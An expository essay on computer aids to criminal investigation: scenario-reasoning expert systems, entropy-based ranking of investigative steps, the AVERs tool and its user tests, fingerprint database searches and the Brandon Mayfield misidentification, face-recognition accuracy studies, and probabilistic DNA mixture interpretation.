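Most expert systems contained rules of thumb about what to conclude, but a scenario fragment only describes how causes lead to an effect, so the program can use it in both directions. If the police have a report that names asphyxiation, the program can reason backward to a death by asphyxiation. If they have no report, it can reason forward from a suspected asphyxiation to a report they could request.

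Storing fragments also saves space, because scenarios overlap. If ten scenarios have 100 elements each and all share the same 80, storing every scenario whole takes 1,000 elements, while storing the shared part once takes 80 + 10 × 20 = 280.

### Four phases

The main example starts with the body of a man, John Doe, hanging from a rope. The investigator selects this evidence from a menu, since few detectives would want to type it as a logical formula. The program then works through four phases.

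1. It enters the evidence, together with facts that need no explanation, such as that a medical examiner and a psychologist are available.
2. It chains backward to causes. It looks for every fragment whose "then" part matches the evidence, and adds the "if" and "assuming" parts as possible causes. A hanging body requires that John was hanging and that he could not, or would not, end it. The program then looks for causes of those causes, and stops when no fragment applies any more.
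3. It chains forward to further evidence. If John killed himself, he was suicidal, so a psychologist who read his diary and talked to his relatives might find signs of it. If someone overpowered him first, a doctor might find defensive injuries on his body.
4. It marks inconsistencies. John cannot have killed himself on purpose and also have died at the hands of someone who hanged him, so the program rules out any scenario that contains both.

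Suicide, homicide and accident all remain possible explanations. The accident in this example is auto-erotic asphyxiation, in which a person restricts his own breathing for sexual pleasure and dies because he fails to free himself in time. A detective who has seen many suicides but no accident of this kind might never think of it, and the program is meant to remind her.

Shen and colleagues later added another backward search, for the possible causes of evidence that nobody has found yet. Before the police test a suspect's hands for gunpowder residue, the program looks for other ways the residue could get there, and finds that an amateur hunter might have it too. The jurors who heard about explosives on the hands of the Birmingham Six needed this kind of reminder. The program could have provided it only if somebody had written a fragment about playing cards, which can produce the same test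 result.

Their version also deletes any explanation that depends on an unconfirmed condition the program isn't allowed to assume. For example, a woman in the lounge hears John scream, and the program proposes that someone attacked him in the garden. This explanation requires the lounge to be near the garden, so the program deletes it if the investigator hasn't entered that fact. These deletions keep the list short, but they can remove the true explanation if the investigator leaves out a detail such as the floor plan.

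### Keeping track of assumptions

After the four phases, the program has a large web of possible events, most of which depend on guesses. It uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a technique Johan de Kleer published in 1986, to track which guesses each event depends on.

Keppens and Schafer explain it with a smaller case, in which a victim has petechiae. It has five assumptions. An attacker strangled the victim ($S$), an attacker poisoned her ($P$), the attacker meant to kill her ($K$), she medicated herself ($M$), and she took an excessive dose ($D$). $S$ and $K$ together lead to asphyxiation. $P$ and $K$ together lead to poisoning, and so do $M$ and $D$. In this small model, asphyxiation and poisoning can each cause petechiae. The system attaches a label to each event, which lists the sets of assumptions that would be enough to produce it:

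$$L(\text{petechiae}) = \{\{S,K\},\ \{P,K\},\ \{M,D\}\}$$

Each inner set describes a possible world. Suppose a nurse then shows that the victim had no access to medicine. $M$ is now impossible, so the system strikes out every set that contains it and leaves

$$L(\text{petechiae}) = \{\{S,K\},\ \{P,K\}\}$$

It doesn't have to reason through the whole case again, because the label already records what depended on $M$.

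Every set in a label must be sufficient for the event and free of contradictions. The system also leaves out sets with unnecessary members, such as $\{S,K,D\}$, since $S$ and $K$ are enough without $D$. The label must also be complete, covering every possible world in which the event could happen, whereas a detective with tunnel vision in effect considers only some of them.

But a label is complete only relative to the fragments in the program. Both remaining sets contain $K$, so it now looks certain that somebody meant to kill the victim. Keppens and Schafer mention in a footnote that certain diseases also cause petechiae, but their small model leaves diseases out. That is fine for explaining labels, but a detective who relied on the model could start looking for a murderer when the victim had died of an illness.

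In the hanging case, the program also has to separate guesses about John from guesses about the investigation. The label for a psychologist's report that John had been suicidal contains one set of three assumptions: John was suicidal, the psychologist examines his state of mind, and she judges it correctly. Only the first is about John. The police can arrange the second, so the program can suggest it as a step to take. The third is a default, which the program accepts until something contradicts it. Seeing this default written out may remind an investigator that psychologists can be wrong.

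### A knife near the body

Suppose the police find a knife near John's hanging body. An investigator who favours suicide or murder might think this rules out an accident. She can ask the program for a scenario that contains the hanging body, the knife and an accidental death. It finds one in which John meant to cut the rope with the knife but failed.

The knife doesn't rule out murder either. Shen and colleagues add a scenario in which a killer used the knife to threaten and overpower John, then left it behind. The investigator may have thought the knife's meaning was obvious before she consulted the software, but now she has to find out which explanation is right, for example by searching the house for signs of earlier hangings.

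Besides prompting her, the program can help her choose what to look for. Petechiae would be a poor choice, since John could have them after a suicide, a murder or an accident. Defensive injuries would be better, because in the program's knowledge base they occur only if someone attacked him.

Relying on logic alone limited the original program. It could find evidence that one scenario predicts and another doesn't, but it couldn't compare how informative two searches would be. Keppens and Schafer also expected that evidence would very rarely flatly contradict a scenario, so the program could seldom rule one out outright.

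### Choosing the next step

Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a stabbing. In the simple version, the police find Smith dead with a knife in his back and suspect Jones, although everything they know also fits another man, Miller. The program recommends checking whether Jones has an alibi. If he was somewhere else, he didn't do it, and nobody has to calculate how strongly his fingerprints or threats count against him.

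In the harder version, Jones may have climbed in through a window as a burglar, or Miller may have stabbed Smith in a fight over the rent. The police could look for garden pollen on Jones's clothes, fibres from Jones on the window frame, or fibres from Miller on Smith or from Smith on Miller. None of these tests would be conclusive. British police had also been under growing pressure to control costs since the 1980s, when an internal market for forensic services began to develop. An officer who can pay for only one test needs a reason for choosing it. If, to save money, she skips a test that might have cleared a suspect, she could endanger a later prosecution.

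To compare such tests, the researchers added probabilities to the fragments. *Probabilistic Abductive Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies in Crime Investigation*, by Keppens, Shen and Schafer, gives the simple example of an investigator who examines a victim's eyes for petechiae and, if they are present, finds them with probability 0.99. The program joins the fragments into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes.

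If an event has several possible causes, the program has to combine their effects. Shen and colleagues do this in estimating how often John had hanged himself before and survived. If he had an auto-erotic habit, they assign probabilities of 0.10 to never, 0.40 to very few times and 0.50 to several times. If he had attempted suicide, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Suppose both are true, and the program takes the higher answer. The result is "never" only if both causes give "never", which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. "Very few" has a probability of 0.425 and "several" 0.505. Multiplying like this is valid only if the two causes work independently, which Shen and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

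The program then measures how uncertain the investigator still is. It uses entropy, which comes from information theory. If the possible explanations have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and exactly one of them is true, the entropy in bits is

$$\varepsilon = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely, which for three explanations gives 1.58 bits. For example, if suicide has a probability of 0.6, homicide 0.2 and accident 0.2, the entropy is 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits.

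If petechiae are equally likely after all three kinds of death, the probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 whether or not a doctor finds them, so looking for them removes no uncertainty.

Suppose next that defensive injuries appear in half of homicides and never otherwise. A doctor who looks for them has a 10% chance of finding them, in which case homicide is certain and the entropy drops to zero. If she finds nothing, which happens 90% of the time, the probability of homicide falls to 0.11, while suicide rises to 0.67 and accident to 0.22, and the entropy is 1.22 bits. The average entropy after the search is therefore 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.22 = 1.10 bits, a reduction of 0.27 bits. The program does this calculation for every available step and puts the one with the lowest average entropy first.

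In the example that Shen and colleagues work out, a blood test has already found anaesthetic in John's body. A murderer could have used it to control him, and John could have taken it before killing himself, but there is no particular reason to expect it in an auto-erotic accident. Suicide now has a probability of 0.49, homicide 0.40 and accident 0.11, which amounts to 1.38 bits. The possible next steps compare as follows:

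| Next step | Average uncertainty left, in bits | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the knot | 0.98 | 29% |
| Examine the body | 1.12 | 19% |
| Look for a cutting instrument | 1.19 | 14% |
| Look for signs of earlier hangings | 1.36 | 1.5% |
| Check the eyes for petechiae | 1.38 | 0% |

(Shen and colleagues print 0.19 for the cutting instrument, but this must be a misprint for 1.19, since 0.19 doesn't fit their percentages.) Examining the knot comes first because it helps to separate suicide from homicide, the two explanations that are still likely. Looking for signs of earlier hangings would mainly help to identify an accident, which has become improbable.

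The ranking is useful, but entropy gives every confusion between explanations the same weight. In the earlier illustration, homicide and accident each had a probability of 0.2, so a perfect test for either would remove 0.72 bits, and the program would rank the two tests equally. Most detectives would want the test for homicide, because mistaking a murder for a suicide leaves a killer free.

The program also looks only one step ahead, so it can overlook two tests that are weak on their own but strong together. Shen and colleagues give a formula for whole sequences of tests, but it requires much more computation. Their interface shows the full list of steps instead of just the best one, because the program doesn't consider everything that may affect an investigator's choice, such as evidence that will soon perish, legal restrictions or her workload.

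Shen and colleagues insist that nobody should use these calculations in court to weigh the evidence against a defendant. The results depend on prior probabilities, such as how likely a man like John was to have an auto-erotic habit, which they think the court should judge. They see the same numbers as helpful in an investigation, because inexperienced officers may underestimate how common suicides and auto-erotic deaths are. But a low starting probability for homicide could push the tests for homicide down the list, and the program would then reproduce the tunnel vision of whoever chose the number. Most of the numbers would be subjective estimates by experienced investigators, and Shen and colleagues concede that exact figures make these estimates look more precise than they are.

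With this extension, the program recommends as well as prompts. An investigator has to decide how John probably died and what to do next. A list of possible causes of death is still a prompt, although showing a probability beside each one would make it close to a recommendation. "Analyse the knot" is plainly a recommendation about what to do next. It does not address guilt, but an officer with a small budget may never order the tests that the program lists last.

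### What the program could not raise

The program can propose only explanations that its fragments allow. In the prototype, the only possible cause of defensive injuries was another person trying to overpower John in order to murder him. If he had been in a fight outside a bar the night before, the program could not have proposed that explanation and would have treated his bruises as a sign of murder. A missing fragment therefore leaves out possible explanations and makes the remaining ones look stronger than they are.

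Keppens and Schafer described their knowledge base as by no means complete, and wrote that the method depends crucially on knowing all reasonable causes of an event. A detective who reads the software's list of explanations may still assume that it is complete.

Someone also has to write all the fragments. Shen and colleagues' network for one case of a hanging body has 43 variables, 28 conditional probability tables and 15 prior distributions. A police force would also need fragments for poisonings, fires, drownings and shootings. The original program had no proper way to represent time and place, although a detective often wants to know first whether a suspect could have reached the scene in time.

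The amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the longest causal chain. If every event has three possible causes, a chain of five steps has 243 possible histories, and a chain of twenty has about 3.5 billion. Storing shared parts only once saves memory, but updating the labels can still take exponential time. Keppens and Schafer thought this would be manageable, because investigators and forensic scientists had told them that the chains in real cases have lengths of one or two digits. That isn't very reassuring, because a two-digit length can be anything from 10 to 99. They acknowledged that it would take a significant number of case studies to find out.

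The papers by Keppens and Schafer and by Shen and colleagues describe software and worked examples, but neither reports a trial with investigators. We therefore don't know from them whether a detective convinced that John killed himself would change her mind after reading the list, or would even open the program. She also chooses what evidence to enter, so if she leaves out a neighbour's statement because she considers it irrelevant, the program can't find the scenarios that would explain it. In *QUIN*, Smit, van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2016) later presented another program that models crime scenarios, again partly to prevent tunnel vision.

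### AVERs, a tool for drawing stories

Researchers in the Netherlands instead let the analyst supply the explanations. Dutch police had assigned crime analysts to critically evaluate ongoing investigations, as van den Braak (2010) explains in *Sensemaking software for crime analysis*. Analysts were supposed to construct several scenarios and choose the best one. Police software such as Analyst's Notebook let them draw a timeline, but not record why a piece of evidence supported or undermined a scenario.

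In *AVERs*, van den Braak, Vreeswijk and Prakken (2007) describe a program designed to fill this gap. It builds on theoretical work by Floris Bex and others. Unlike a knowledge-based system, they write, it "does not reason itself". The analyst draws events as boxes and connects them with arrows from cause to effect to form a story, then attaches quotations from witness statements and other documents to the events they support.

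In the example, a burglary case, the prosecution claimed that a man named King climbed into a family's back yard and entered a child's bedroom, where he stepped on a toy. The noise set off the dog, King ran outside, and the father and his brother caught and beat him. King admitted he had been in the yard but said the wind had blown the door open against the toy and then shut again.

Once the analyst has drawn both stories, AVERs marks the facts that each explains. King's story leaves out why he was in the yard. It also implies that the door slammed with a loud bang, but the family testified that there had been none. The prosecution's story explains everything in the diagram, so it looks better.

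This comparison is useful, but counting explained facts favours the side that has written the longer story. A defendant has no duty to provide a complete story, and an innocent one may not know, for example, why a toy made a noise in someone else's house.

When an analyst links a statement to an event, AVERs prompts her to say whether the witness is truthful. If she answers no, it adds an objection to the diagram. Its prompts are stock questions that apply to any witness in any case, so it would never suggest that the wind opened the door unless somebody had already thought of it. AVERs does not use fragments, so it avoids the problem of missing ones, but it cannot do most of what Keppens and Schafer wanted their program to do.

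### The user tests

Unlike Keppens and Schafer, the Dutch team reported tests with users. Eleven students and academic staff, most of them from a law faculty, tried AVER, the predecessor of AVERs. They rated its ease of use fairly well, at about 16 on average on a scale from 4 to 20. Three couldn't work out how to use the argument patterns that connect evidence to events and trigger the critical questions.

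The team then tested whether people understand its diagrams. In *Representing causal knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis*, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues (2008) showed diagrams to 14 law students and 13 doctoral students with law degrees, and asked them to label the arrows. The participants understood story diagrams whether the arrow ran from the shot to the wound or the reverse. Diagrams of testimony were harder. When the arrow ran from the statement to the event, as in AVERs, participants read an average of 2.85 out of 4 as the researchers had predicted, compared with 1.11 out of 2 when it ran the other way. This supports the way AVERs draws its arrows, but it doesn't show that anyone reasons better with the diagrams.

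In the most relevant experiment, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues tested 16 people, most of them working crime analysts, at the Dutch police academy in Zutphen (*Utilizing compression and refinement to handle large cases in crime analysis*). During a three-hour session, everyone used AVERs to analyse the same simplified murder case. Eight had a version that let them unfold the details of a single link or insert a new event into a link they had already drawn. The other eight had a simpler version, in which they could only hide or show all details of one type at once. One of the researchers then graded the diagrams without knowing which version each person had used.

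| Measure | Version with extra features | Simpler version | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (out of 32) | 16.25 | 15.50 | 0.40 |
| Structure (out of 15) | 6.00 | 4.75 | 0.24 |
| Soundness (out of 20) | 6.25 | 1.88 | 0.04 |
| Understanding of the case (out of 16) | 14.88 | 14.14 | 0.16 |
| Time taken | 55 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.06 |

The group using the version with extra features scored higher on every measure, but only the difference in soundness was statistically significant. Soundness meant using arguments to connect evidence to the story, keeping causes separate from evidence, and stating reasons for doubt. The researchers compared several measures on very small groups, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. Both groups also scored poorly, although the case was simple. The group with the extra features earned less than a third of the points for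 soundness and about half of those for completeness. On average, the analysts rated the program's user-friendliness at 2.80 out of 5, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory. The main complaints were that it was slow and had no undo function.

Both groups used AVERs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the analysts would have done better or worse with pencil and paper. It also didn't measure tunnel vision. To do that, researchers could stage a case in which the obvious suspect is innocent, give the software to only half of the detectives, and count how many in each half identify the real culprit. Larger evaluations of such tools followed. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on VALCRI, a European system for crime analysts, 214 officers from 50 agencies took part in evaluating it. The number of participants doesn't establish whether the system would have kept an innocent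 suspect out of prison.

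## Fingerprint, face and DNA software beside the forensic examiner, 1980s to 2026

Forensic examiners were already using computers every day while crime analysts were still trying out new software in small experiments. Police forces began to buy fingerprint search systems in the 1980s, and programs that compare faces and interpret DNA followed. Formally, the examiner still draws the conclusion, and laboratories describe all of these tools as aids. But fingerprint databases made the examiner's comparisons harder, and DNA software does a calculation that no examiner could do by hand.

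### Searching a fingerprint database

Before computers, an examiner mostly compared a mark from a crime scene with the prints of people the police already suspected. With a searchable database, she can start from the mark alone. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes how the FBI's system, IAFIS, worked in 2004:

1. The examiner marks features of the fingerprint on a digital image, mainly points where a ridge ends or splits in two.
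2. The computer compares these features with the stored prints and gives the prints scores for similarity.
3. It returns a ranked list of the 10 to 20 prints with the highest scores.
4. The examiner compares the mark with the candidates and decides whether one of them came from the same finger.
5. If she thinks so, a second examiner checks her conclusion.

In a list of 20 candidates, at least 19 are normally wrong, so the list is closer to a prompt than to a recommendation, although the ranking gives some indication of the answer. The computer also rejects every other print in the database without human review, which is automated decision-making. Rejecting a print does not send anyone to jail, and at worst lets a guilty person escape notice.

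Innocent people have more to fear from the list. Suppose a smudged mark shows so little detail that one in a million prints from other fingers would look like a match. If the police compare the mark with one innocent suspect's finger, the chance of a false resemblance is one in a million. If they search 50 million prints and the true source is not among them, they should expect

$$50{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 50$$

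prints that look like a match, all from the wrong people. Examiners call these close non-matches. The chance that the database contains none is about $e^{-50}$, which is practically zero. A list of 20 has no room for all 50, so in this example every candidate on it could be a convincing mistake.

The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, and the rate for a clear mark would be far lower. At one in a billion, the same search of 50 million prints would find a close non-match about one time in twenty. But some databases are much larger. IAFIS covered over 47 million people in 2004, or over 470 million prints at ten per person. In simulations, *Relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size* found that larger databases tend to contain more close non-matches, though they also make it easier overall to tell true matches from false ones.

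### Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint on the bag. An FBI examiner searched the bureau's fingerprint database, IAFIS, which returned 20 candidates, and he concluded that the print matched the fourth. He then stopped comparing, as the laboratory's practice allowed. A retired examiner with 35 years of experience verified the match.

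The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. His prints were on file from a teenage arrest for burglary, a charge that was later dismissed. The FBI found no evidence that he had recently been abroad, but it watched him around the clock and arrested him on 6 May. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Inspector General, records that on 19 May the Spanish police named an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. Mayfield went free the next day, after 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised.

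The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's explanation of how several experienced people made this mistake starts with the resemblance between the two men's fingerprints. The examiner had charted 15 features that the mark shared with Mayfield's print. Ten of them also fit Daoud's print, in roughly the same positions and with the same number of ridges between them. The expert whom the court appointed to check the FBI's work made the same mistake. He said afterwards that he had never seen or read of prints from two different people sharing eight features, and that many American laboratories were comfortable making an identification with eight.

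Eight matching points may have been enough when examiners compared a mark with a handful of suspects. A search of millions of prints finds the rare close matches from different people, because it selects the prints most similar to the mark. The Inspector General makes the same point, noting that the system worked exactly as intended when it returned Mayfield's print.

The other causes were human. Five of the 15 features did not exist on Daoud's finger. The mark was blurred in those places, and the examiner apparently saw features there because he had already seen them in Mayfield's print. One corner of the mark plainly did not fit, so he explained it as a separate touch. His unit chief accepted this but later said the corner had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two colleagues who looked at the prints informally also noticed differences, but neither had time to finish.

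Two reviews disagreed about whether automation bias contributed to the error. An international panel of fingerprint experts, which met for two days in June 2004, thought that the power of the computer match had helped to create an expectation that the prints would match. The Inspector General, who had more material and more time, listed excessive faith in IAFIS among the explanations that had not contributed. The ranking supports the Inspector General, since Mayfield was the fourth candidate and an examiner who simply deferred to the computer would have chosen the first. The examiner made his own comparison in the usual way, although IAFIS had given him a much harder one than he was used to.

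Ken Smith, who sat on the panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had started with a computer search. We can't calculate how much riskier searches are without knowing what share of all identifications started with one. But unless that share was very large, identifications that start with a search are probably more likely to be wrong.

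### Moving the true match up and down the list

The order of the candidates might also influence examiners. Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested this in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, using 160 marks of medium or low quality. For each mark, search software produced a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints. They inserted the true match into about half of the lists they sent out, either first, near the top, near the bottom or last.

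Twenty-three qualified examiners received the lists as part of their normal work and did not know about the experiment. They had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. Each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

Examiners failed to identify the true match in 27% of the comparisons that included it, either ruling it out or calling the result inconclusive. The miss rate was 26% when the match was first on the candidate list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the very end, and these differences were not statistically significant. But examiners spent longer on the first candidate than on any other. When they compared quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list than one at the top, though this difference shrank when they took more time.

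They also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which can't be right, so she had probably clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were still concentrated near the top of the lists.

Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity alone can't explain this, because examiners sometimes chose a wrong print near the top when the right one was further down the same list. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because the software had put the most similar wrong prints near the top, and examiners may have been misled by the resemblance rather than the rank. Twelve errors are also too few to support a firm conclusion, and a database of 3,000 people contains far fewer close non-matches than the FBI's.

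Shuffling the list, an obvious remedy, may protect some innocent people near the top but also lead examiners to miss more true matches. In a second experiment, with new prints, Dror and Wertheim shuffled some of the lists, and examiners missed significantly more true matches on those. Changing the spread of the scores had no clear effect.

### How often examiners are wrong

In 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the first large test of fingerprint examiners on prints from known fingers. The Office of Justice Programs reports 0.1% false positives, where an examiner matched prints from different people, and 7.5% false negatives.

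The FBI has since replaced IAFIS with a larger and more accurate system. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 examiners on prints that this system had found. Each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs without knowing the proportion, according to To and Cuellar's *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026). Examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs. One examiner made most of these mistakes, and no two examiners wrongly identified the same pair. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database produced more false identifications, as they had worried it would.

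Koehler and Liu got a very different result when they studied a compulsory test that gave 125 fingerprint agencies two pairs of close non-matches, according to Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020). On one pair, 17 of the 107 agencies that gave an answer (15.9%) wrongly declared a match. On the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) did.

The two studies are compatible. Hicklin and colleagues averaged over 151 non-matching pairs, most of which were probably not very similar, while Koehler and Liu's figures come from two pairs that were very similar. Koehler and Liu's figures are therefore more relevant to an innocent person whose finger resembles the mark. The two sets of figures can't be combined because nobody knows how often such similar pairs turn up in real searches.

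An error rate per comparison can also be much smaller than the error rate per search. If an examiner had a 0.2% chance of wrongly identifying each of 20 candidates, about one search in 25 would end in a false identification when the true source was not among them. That estimate is certainly too pessimistic for most examiners, since one person made most of the errors, but a defendant cannot know whether that person handled his case.

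Software is easier to test than examiners, because testers can run it on thousands of prints and every laboratory that buys it gets the same program. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. The best program failed to put the true match among its first five candidates in about 2% of searches. The examiners in Dror and Wertheim's experiment overlooked the true match 27% of the time when it was in front of them. These rates are not directly comparable, because the prints were different and ranking candidates is easier than declaring a match. They do suggest that a missed culprit is now more likely to be the examiner's mistake than the computer's.

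Knorr and Davis report in *Next Generation Identification system* that the FBI Laboratory reduced the number of candidates its examiners compare per search because the new algorithm was more accurate. Examiners now have less work and see fewer near-misses, but the computer alone rejects candidates that a person would once have checked.

*Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* notes that experts still make the final judgement with limited standardised criteria, so two of them can disagree about the same pair of prints. In *Likelihood Ratio Model in AFIS* (2025), Eric Ray, who works for the search-software company IDEMIA, presented tests of a tool that would express the strength of a match as a number. If examiners adopt it, the search system will both suggest whom to compare and recommend how much weight to give the comparison.

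### Comparing faces

Researchers have compared experts and software more directly on faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues gave 184 people 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be very difficult, and asked how confident they were that each pair showed the same person. Everyone except the students among them had three months and could use their own tools.

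The researchers scored each person by the chance that she would rate a randomly chosen matching pair higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Someone who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Who or what judged the faces | Score (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 reviewers, who do quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers (people with a natural talent for faces) | 0.83 |
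| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

In two years, algorithms improved from the level of students to slightly above that of the typical professional. When the researchers averaged the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm, the median score was 1, higher than for the algorithm alone or for two examiners together. The examiner and the algorithm tended to make different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's.

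Twenty pairs is a small sample, and face algorithms have improved a great deal since 2017, so the table is mainly of historical interest. But the way the ratings were combined still matters. The examiners never saw the algorithm's rating, and a computer averaged the two independent ratings. In a police laboratory, that would make the examiner one input to an automatic calculation.

Usually, though, people see the software's answer and then decide. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments, published in 2023 as *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*. Participants judged whether pairs of faces matched, with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct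 its mistakes, even on pairs that people normally find easy.

The participants in these experiments were not trained face examiners, who might have done better. But they were less accurate than the software, and giving them the final decision reduced accuracy. This is evidence against the common assumption that a human check can only improve a machine's answer. A laboratory that wants the benefit Phillips and colleagues found should probably have examiners record their opinions before they see the computer's result.

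### DNA mixtures

A good DNA sample from one person is fairly easy to interpret. But a trace from a knife handle may contain DNA from four people, some of it degraded, and parts of one person's profile may be missing or hidden by someone else's. Laboratories used to give up on many such samples. They now use probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how well different combinations of people would explain the result.

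The software's answer is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence $E$ is if one hypothesis is true than if a stated alternative is true:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose a knife carries DNA from a victim and one other person. $H_1$ is that the other person is the suspect, and $H_2$ is that he is an unknown man unrelated to the suspect. At each location a laboratory tests, everyone has two genetic variants, one from each parent. At one location the sample shows variants A, B and C. The victim has A and B, so C must come from the other person. If the test detected every variant, his type is AC, BC or CC. The software compares how strongly each variant shows up in the sample and weights each type by how well it fits.

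| Type of the other person | Share of the population | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| C and C | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The suspect has two Cs, so the top of the ratio is 0.8. For the bottom, the software multiplies each weight by the share of people with that type and adds the results, which gives 0.008 + 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.014. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.014, or about 57, so at this location the evidence is about 57 times more probable if the suspect handled the knife than if a stranger did.

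The ratio depends on the question the analyst asks. If the other person under $H_2$ is the suspect's brother, it falls from 57 to about 3, because brothers often share variants. The number of people in the mixture also matters. With three people, somebody without a C could still have touched the knife, since the third person could have left the C. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, explains that the analyst chooses both the hypotheses and the number of contributors. The software then does hundreds of thousands of calculations that nobody could do by hand.

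Real programs work across about twenty locations and multiply the ratios, so small differences in their assumptions can produce enormous differences in the result. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), Thompson described an American case in which two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same evidence. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed DNA, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. An analyst running one of these programs can spot an absurd result, such as strong support for including someone whose variants are plainly missing, but cannot tell by looking at the sample whether the right number is 24 or 1.2 million.

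The guidance that Sallavaci cites describes the software as a tool to assist the analyst, not to replace her evaluation. Fingerprint search software assists by finding candidates for her to compare. This software does the central reasoning itself, and the analyst sets it up and reports the result. She is still legally the expert, so a proposed American rule for machine output offered without an expert would normally not affect her.

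Critics argue that likelihood ratios have no place in criminal trials. They say the ratio seems to answer the jury's question, and that comparing a prosecution hypothesis with one the laboratory made up for the defence undermines the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci replies that this misunderstands both the expert's role and the presumption. A likelihood ratio describes the strength of one piece of evidence, and jurors still have to weigh it with everything else. For example, a suspect may have left the trace on a knife by handling it in his own kitchen. I think Sallavaci is right about the logic, but whether jurors understand a figure like 16.7 million this way is an empirical question.

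A good argument for using software to interpret DNA mixtures is that it is easier to test than an analyst working by eye. The analyst may also be influenced by knowing whom the police suspect. A laboratory can mix DNA from known volunteers and check whether the program supports the true contributors and rejects everyone else. It can repeat this hundreds of times, with weak and strong samples, to find where the program stops being reliable. These tests can't prove that a particular ratio is correct, since there is no true ratio to compare it with. They also provide little evidence about how the program performs on samples with more contributors, or less DNA, than the ones tested.

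### Levels of algorithm use

In *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021), Swofford and Champod proposed a scale designed for forensic work, unlike Parasuraman and colleagues' ten levels. At level 0 the examiner evaluates the evidence without an algorithm. At levels 1 and 2 her judgement is the basis of the conclusion, and an algorithm supports or checks it. At level 3 she takes the algorithm's output into account when forming her opinion. At level 4 the output is the main basis of the conclusion and she oversees it, and at level 5 the algorithm works alone.

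DNA mixture software belongs at about level 4. A fingerprint comparison after a database search can be as low as level 0, because the examiner does all the evaluation herself. Mayfield's case would therefore score as almost purely human work, although the FBI would never have noticed him without the computer. The scale covers how an examiner weighs the evidence, but not how someone became a candidate.

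Dror and Wertheim describe a simpler division of technology into three kinds, taken from earlier work by Dror and Mnookin. The first only saves effort, as a calculator does. The second works as a partner and contributes something the expert can't. The third, such as a breath test for alcohol, in effect produces the result, leaving the human "to operate in its shadow". Fingerprint searches belong to the second group, while DNA mixture software is moving towards the third. Osborne adds that people can lose skills they no longer practise, so an examiner who could challenge the software today may be unable to in ten years.

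### Investigative leads

Some laboratories send out the results of a search before an examiner has finished the full comparison. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center reports possible fingerprint matches to the police as investigative leads. In one year examiners there searched 11,812 prints, and about a fifth produced a lead. The county's and the FBI's databases were each nearly five times more likely to produce a lead than the state's.

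Facial recognition software turns a face from a security video into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for millions of driving licence or arrest photographs, and returns the most similar faces. As with fingerprints, a larger database is more likely to contain a close match to the wrong person, and security camera images are often of worse quality than fingerprints. In 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, estimated that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. Police departments therefore also label these results "investigative lead only", meaning that they are not supposed to justify an arrest.

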